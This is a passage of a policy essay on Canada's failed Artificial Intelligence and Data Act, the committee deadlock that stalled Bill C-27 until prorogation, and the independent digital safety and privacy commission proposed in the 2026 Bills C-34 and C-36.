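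Cost was another consideration. Discussing the proposed privacy tribunal, Champagne told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he was "not inclined to create new structures" (*Evidence*, 2023). He also said that the government had increased the Privacy Commissioner's funding by nearly $20 million, because new powers would mean little without money to use them. An AI commissioner with a separate office would have needed staff, premises and technical equipment before investigating anyone, and ISED could have provided much of this from the start.

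Another argument for leaving the final decision to a minister is democratic accountability. An order to withdraw an AI system could put a company out of business or take away a service that hospitals rely on. A minister has to defend such a decision in the House of Commons and can lose office over it. An agent of Parliament would appear before committees, but voters could not remove that person.

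I think this argument justifies much of the division of work in the November amendments, under which the commissioner would investigate and the Minister would decide. It does not justify letting the Minister ignore the commissioner's findings without giving reasons, because members of Parliament can hold a minister to account only for decisions they know about.

### The alternatives

In November 2022, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, by Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, proposed that the commissioner be an agent of Parliament. Balsillie and colleagues drafted legal text for this idea in 2024, borrowing heavily from the part of the Privacy Act that sets up the Privacy Commissioner's office. Cabinet would have appointed the commissioner after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both houses. The commissioner would have served a renewable seven-year term,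 and cabinet could have removed the commissioner only for cause and at the request of both houses. The commissioner would have had separate staff and reported directly to Parliament.

The draft would have dealt with dismissal and removed the commissioner from a department that promoted AI. It would also have let the public file complaints, which the commissioner could have used as grounds for an audit. If the post became vacant, cabinet could have appointed a temporary replacement for up to six months, and the Minister would no longer have stepped in.

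The draft was weaker on enforcement than was apparently intended. It would have let either the commissioner or the Minister stop a system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm, but it left the section 16 power to order corrections or a withdrawal after an audit with the Minister. If hiring software ranked women lower, an independent commissioner could have proved the bias and still had to wait for the Minister to act or delegate the power. The draft also added a separate offence of obstructing the commissioner, with a maximum fine of $1,000 copied from the Privacy Act. A large company would hardly notice that amount, whereas the obstruction offence already in AIDA carried maximum fines in the millions.

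This model would have had drawbacks. It required a new institution and would have put more distance between the people enforcing the rules and the people writing them. It also would not have guaranteed the commissioner enough money. Balsillie and colleagues wanted the budget to grow with the AI industry, but their text included no way to make that happen.

In 2022 Tessono and colleagues also wanted an independent tribunal to impose penalties. Bill C-27 already included one for privacy cases. Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, told INDU that the Privacy Commissioner would recommend penalties and the tribunal would impose them. Champagne said the aim was to avoid having the same body act as judge and executioner. The same reasoning applies to AI, but AIDA let cabinet decide who would impose penalties. By 2024, Balsillie and colleagues wanted the commissioner to decide whether a company had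 committed a violation, which would have been quicker but would have had the commissioner both investigate and judge the same case.

A tribunal would have made penalties fairer and harder for a minister to influence. But it could only have acted on cases brought to it, so a minister might still have protected a company by doing nothing. It would also have added expense and delay, although Parliament could have limited both by giving AI cases to the privacy tribunal. Opposition members also worried about costs, because the Competition Bureau had recently had to pay $13 million after its case against the merger of the telecommunications companies Rogers and Shaw. Masse said he would not support a privacy tribunal that could make the Privacy Commissioner pay in the same way.

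The smallest change would have been to keep the commissioner in ISED but have cabinet appoint them for a fixed term. At meeting 111, Tessono asked for a cabinet appointment, along with much stronger powers. Bill C-27 already gave members of the privacy tribunal fixed terms and allowed their removal only for cause. Parliament could have used the same wording for the commissioner without creating another organisation or separating enforcement from policy.

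A fixed term would have made it safer for the commissioner to refuse the Minister's request for an audit. But the Minister would still have influenced cabinet's choice of commissioner, and ISED would still have controlled the budget and staff. In the hiring case, the commissioner could have used the annual report to criticise the Minister's inaction without fear of dismissal, but the company could have kept selling the software.

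## The end of the bill in January 2025 and the regulator proposed in 2026

INDU never voted on any of these designs. When Bill C-27 died in January 2025, the committee was still working on the privacy act, which came first in the bill, and had not reached AIDA. In June 2026 the government proposed a different regulator, an independent commission with power over AI chatbots and private-sector privacy but not over AI systems in general.

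### From second reading to clause 2

The House of Commons voted twice on the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023, approving the two privacy parts by 205 to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112 (House of Commons, *Journals*, 2023). The separate vote gave members a chance to drop the AI law and keep the privacy reforms, but the Conservatives opposed both and the other parties supported both. Only Kevin Vuong, an independent, voted for the privacy parts and against AIDA.

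The idea of separating AIDA from the privacy reforms came back on 30 November 2023, two days after INDU received the full AIDA amendments. Members debated a motion to split the bill in two, and Conservatives argued that AIDA was weak and outdated and could delay the privacy reforms (openparliament.ca, 2023). The bill was not split, and a dispute about privacy eventually delayed AIDA.

INDU began its clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024, taking the bill in order. Clause 2 contained the entire privacy act, and the chair told members that they had proposed 156 amendments to it. The first passed by six votes to five, according to openparliament.ca. Members also discussed whether the act's schedule needed a number. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins took the government's renumbering and its 55 amendments as signs that it had got a lot wrong, according to openparliament.ca.

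On 22 May 2024, members of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology agreed unanimously on a definition of sensitive information, which covered data such as health, religion and biometrics. The same day, the Conservative Ryan Williams moved amendment CPC-9, which is printed in full in the committee's minutes. It would have removed the proposed privacy tribunal and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. Companies could have challenged a penalty in court, but the court could not have ordered the Privacy Commissioner to pay their legal costs.

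### The dispute over the tribunal

CPC-9 was still unresolved four months later. Perkins called the tribunal an extra layer of bureaucracy. The Bloc Québécois member, Jean-Denis Garon, said all three opposition parties disagreed with creating it. Those parties held six of the committee's eleven votes, so they could have outvoted the five Liberals and removed the tribunal if they had stayed united and the amendment had come to a vote.

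Perkins accused the Liberals of preventing that vote by filibustering, or talking to use up time, for five of the ten meetings on clause-by-clause review. Ryan Turnbull, the Minister's parliamentary secretary, replied that members from every party had been asking officials legitimate questions. Brian Masse of the NDP thought the government had been delaying. Garon saw filibusters on both sides and said the blockage was "everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time".

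On 23 September 2024 Turnbull proposed a break from studying the bill. He acknowledged that the committee was at "a bit of an impasse" and wanted to use the time to negotiate, according to openparliament.ca. Under his plan, INDU would spend two more meetings on the bill, study credit card fees and practices for two weeks, and return to the bill on 21 October. Turnbull wanted no further interruptions after that, but the committee accepted an amendment from Perkins that let it take up other studies, according to the minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

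The meeting on 26 September turned out to be the last on Bill C-27. It lasted less than two hours, and members spent most of that time on a green technology fund and subsidies for electric vehicle plants. They discussed CPC-9 for only a few minutes. The chair predicted at the start that nobody would have questions for the ISED officials, and later sent them home early.

The rest of the meeting was about who was to blame for the bill's slow progress. The day before, the Minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had told reporters in Montreal that the opposition parties had spent over a year slowing the bill down. Perkins moved that INDU send the Minister a letter rejecting this account and asking him to make the Liberals stop filibustering. He eventually withdrew the motion, and the chair agreed to send a milder letter urging Champagne to be more careful in his public comments.

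Champagne's account was at least incomplete. The government took ten months to bring the bill from tabling to a second reading vote, then rewrote much of AIDA during the hearings. It also defended a tribunal that most of the committee did not want. But the Conservatives used meetings set aside for the bill to debate other subjects, which Garon described as another filibuster.

Masse told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that reaching AIDA was "probably logistically not even possible", even if Parliament ran its full term, because the bill would still have to go through the Senate. He wanted to save the work on privacy, where he believed the parties could agree.

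INDU did not return to the bill on 21 October. According to the House of Commons list of its work, the committee held meetings that autumn on subjects including credit cards and telephone contracts. Mondaq reported that the committee confirmed on 21 November that the review would stay paused until at least February 2025.

In December the Bloc member Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay asked Champagne when he would offer a way out. Champagne said the government was "willing" to look at the tribunal and would propose something very soon, but gave no date, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #151 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He also said it would take a commitment from all the parties.

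### Prorogation

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ended Bill C-27 and other digital bills (Fasken, 2025). The law firm Blakes noted in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) that a future government would have to reintroduce the bill and start again to revive it.

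The immediate cause of the bill's death had nothing to do with AI. Two and a half years after the Minister tabled it, the bill was still in committee because of the slow start, the late amendments and the fight over the tribunal. The proposed AI commissioner's lack of independence played no direct part in the final deadlock. Criticism of AIDA may have contributed indirectly, since it led the government to rewrite the act and gave the committee more to cover in its hearings.

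AIDA would probably not have passed even without prorogation. INDU was not going to resume before February and had many amendments to consider before it reached Part 3. The bill would then have needed to pass the House and the Senate in a year when an election was expected. The parties might have saved the privacy reforms by dropping AIDA, as Masse seemed to suggest.

### Government policy after AIDA

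In May 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The next month Solomon said Canada would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. He intended to focus on privacy and data protection and did not plan to bring back Bill C-27 as a whole.

This approach separated the subjects that Bill C-27 had combined. On 4 June 2026 Carney launched a national AI strategy, AI for All. Two bills followed within eleven days, one on online safety and one on privacy. Neither is a general AI law. The online safety bill covers only some kinds of AI service, and Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the privacy bill contains no AI-specific legislation like AIDA.

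The change also affected the old argument about conflicts of interest. If AIDA had passed and cabinet had put Solomon, the minister responsible for AI innovation, in charge of it, he could have chosen the AI commissioner and decided whether to act on an audit. Under the 2026 bills, a commission would make the enforcement decisions.

### Bill C-34 and AI chatbots

Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would enact the Digital Safety Act, which would set duties for companies, and the Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, which would create a regulator to enforce those duties.

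The duties would apply to social media, chatbots and a third category called online services. Companies would have to protect children, act responsibly and be transparent about their services. Social media companies would also have 24 hours to take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the law would be among the first in Canada to place safety duties directly on companies that run AI chatbots.

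Bill C-34's rules for chatbots overlap with the duties for general-purpose systems in the November 2023 amendments to AIDA. But the AIDA duties would have applied regardless of what customers used a system for, whereas Bill C-34 regulates a chatbot as a service to the public. A company that sold a language model to banks or hospitals, without running a chatbot itself, might have had duties under AIDA but none under Bill C-34.

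The government argues that the bill is needed because voluntary action has not kept up with the scale, speed and severity of online harms. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* adds that Canadians increasingly expect public oversight of major online services, especially those that children use. Miller said he wanted to put more responsibility on the platforms so that parents did not have to deal with the problem alone.

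The commission would have the power to inspect companies, enforce compliance and impose administrative penalties. The Western Standard reported that the maximum penalty would be $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is higher. Bill C-27's privacy act had the same cap.

But one criticism of AIDA also applies to the 2026 proposal. DLA Piper (2026) warned that the scope of the new obligations was "largely unknown" because the government would settle much of it in regulations. Even an independent commission could not enforce rules that had not yet been made, and companies and parents may have to wait for the regulations to learn what a safe chatbot must do.

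### Bill C-36 and the larger commission

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, the government's third attempt to replace the federal privacy law for businesses, after bills introduced in 2020 and 2022 died before becoming law. The commission proposed in Bill C-34 would administer the new privacy act, so Bill C-36 would not create a second regulator. It would rename that commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada.

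Cabinet would appoint all five of the commission's full-time members, according to Gowling WLG. Cabinet would designate one of them as the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who would run a division of the commission, handle complaints and investigate companies. Fasken (2026) notes that either the company or the complainant could ask the commission to review the commissioner's decisions. The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties. It would also write guidance, coordinate with other regulators and publish annual reports.

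This division of work resembles the November 2023 plan for AI, except that the commission, not the Minister, would decide what to order after an investigation. A minister therefore could not protect a company simply by ignoring the results.

The table compares the two proposals, using the version of AIDA with the November 2023 amendments.

| | AI and Data Commissioner | Commission proposed in 2026 |
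|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment? | The Minister, who could leave the post empty | Cabinet |
| Where does the regulator sit? | Inside ISED | In an independent commission |
| Who investigates? | The commissioner | The commission on online safety, and its privacy commissioner on personal data |
| Who can order a company to change? | The Minister | The commission |
| Who imposes administrative penalties? | Left to cabinet regulations | The commission |
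| Which AI systems are covered? | General-purpose systems and seven classes of high-impact use | Chatbot services, and other AI where a company's use of personal data falls under the privacy act |

Appointment by cabinet would be an improvement on letting one minister name the commissioner. It would not by itself make the commission independent, because cabinet would still choose all five members. Their independence would also depend on the length of their terms, the grounds for removing them and the commission's control over its budget.

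Ministers could also try to influence the commission's work without giving it orders. Solomon plans to ask it for guidance on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set each customer's price. The bill does not mention the practice, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*. Such a request is milder than the Minister's power under the 2023 amendments to make the AI commissioner conduct a well-founded audit. But it would leave a politically important question to a regulator that does not yet exist, when Parliament could answer it in the bill.

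The new commission would be stronger than the AI commissioner but would deal less with AI. Under the 2023 amendments, the AI commissioner could have audited the hiring software that ranks women below equally qualified men. The Digital Safety Act would probably not cover that software, because it is not a chatbot or a social media service. The privacy commissioner might be able to investigate how the company used applicants' personal data, which is a separate question from whether the ranking was fair. The main remedy for the bias would still be human rights law.

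### The Privacy Commissioner's lost role

The most contentious part of Bill C-36's design is that it would transfer oversight of privacy in the private sector from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the new commission. The Privacy Commissioner, who currently oversees privacy in both government and business, would keep only government. BetaKit described the result as a "super-regulator" in *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*.

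In Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul*, one commentator said that most of the bill's substance was similar to that of the earlier bill, but that the loss of the Privacy Commissioner's role had surprised the whole privacy field. Guilmain, who had worked on Gowling WLG's guide to AIDA, pointed out that many provinces have a single privacy office for the public and private sectors.

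Splitting the work has drawbacks. The Privacy Commissioner's office already has staff who know how to investigate companies, and the new commission would have to hire or transfer such people before it could do much. Some cases would also involve both regulators, for instance if a government department bought an AI service from a company that misused people's data.

There is still a reasonable case for one regulator of digital companies. A chatbot that encouraged children to share secrets and then stored their conversations could raise questions of both safety and privacy. A single commission could investigate these together, and the company would not risk conflicting instructions from two regulators. But this is not a reason to build the combined regulator from scratch. Parliament could have given the Privacy Commissioner more powers, or required the two bodies to conduct joint investigations.

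The plan also changes who appoints and oversees the regulator. For AI, a cabinet-appointed commission would be more independent of ministers than an official inside ISED. For private-sector privacy, a commission whose members cabinet chooses would replace an agent of Parliament. Critics of AIDA had wanted the AI commissioner to become more like the Privacy Commissioner, but Bill C-36 moves much of the Privacy Commissioner's work to the new commission.

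Bill C-36 also settles the dispute that stalled Bill C-27 in a way the opposition had not proposed. It has no tribunal, as all three opposition parties wanted, but it gives the tribunal's power over penalties to the new commission. CPC-9 would have given that power to the Privacy Commissioner. The bill only partly answers Champagne's concern about one body acting as judge and executioner, because the privacy commissioner would belong to the commission that reviewed the commissioner's decisions.

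Separate bills should make it easier for members to support one reform and reject the other, which Bill C-27 made difficult. But Bill C-36, the privacy bill, relies on the commission that Bill C-34 would create. If Bill C-34 failed, the government would have to amend Bill C-36 or find it another regulator. In August 2026 both bills were waiting for their first debate at second reading, according to the Parliament of Canada's official records, *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) and *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).
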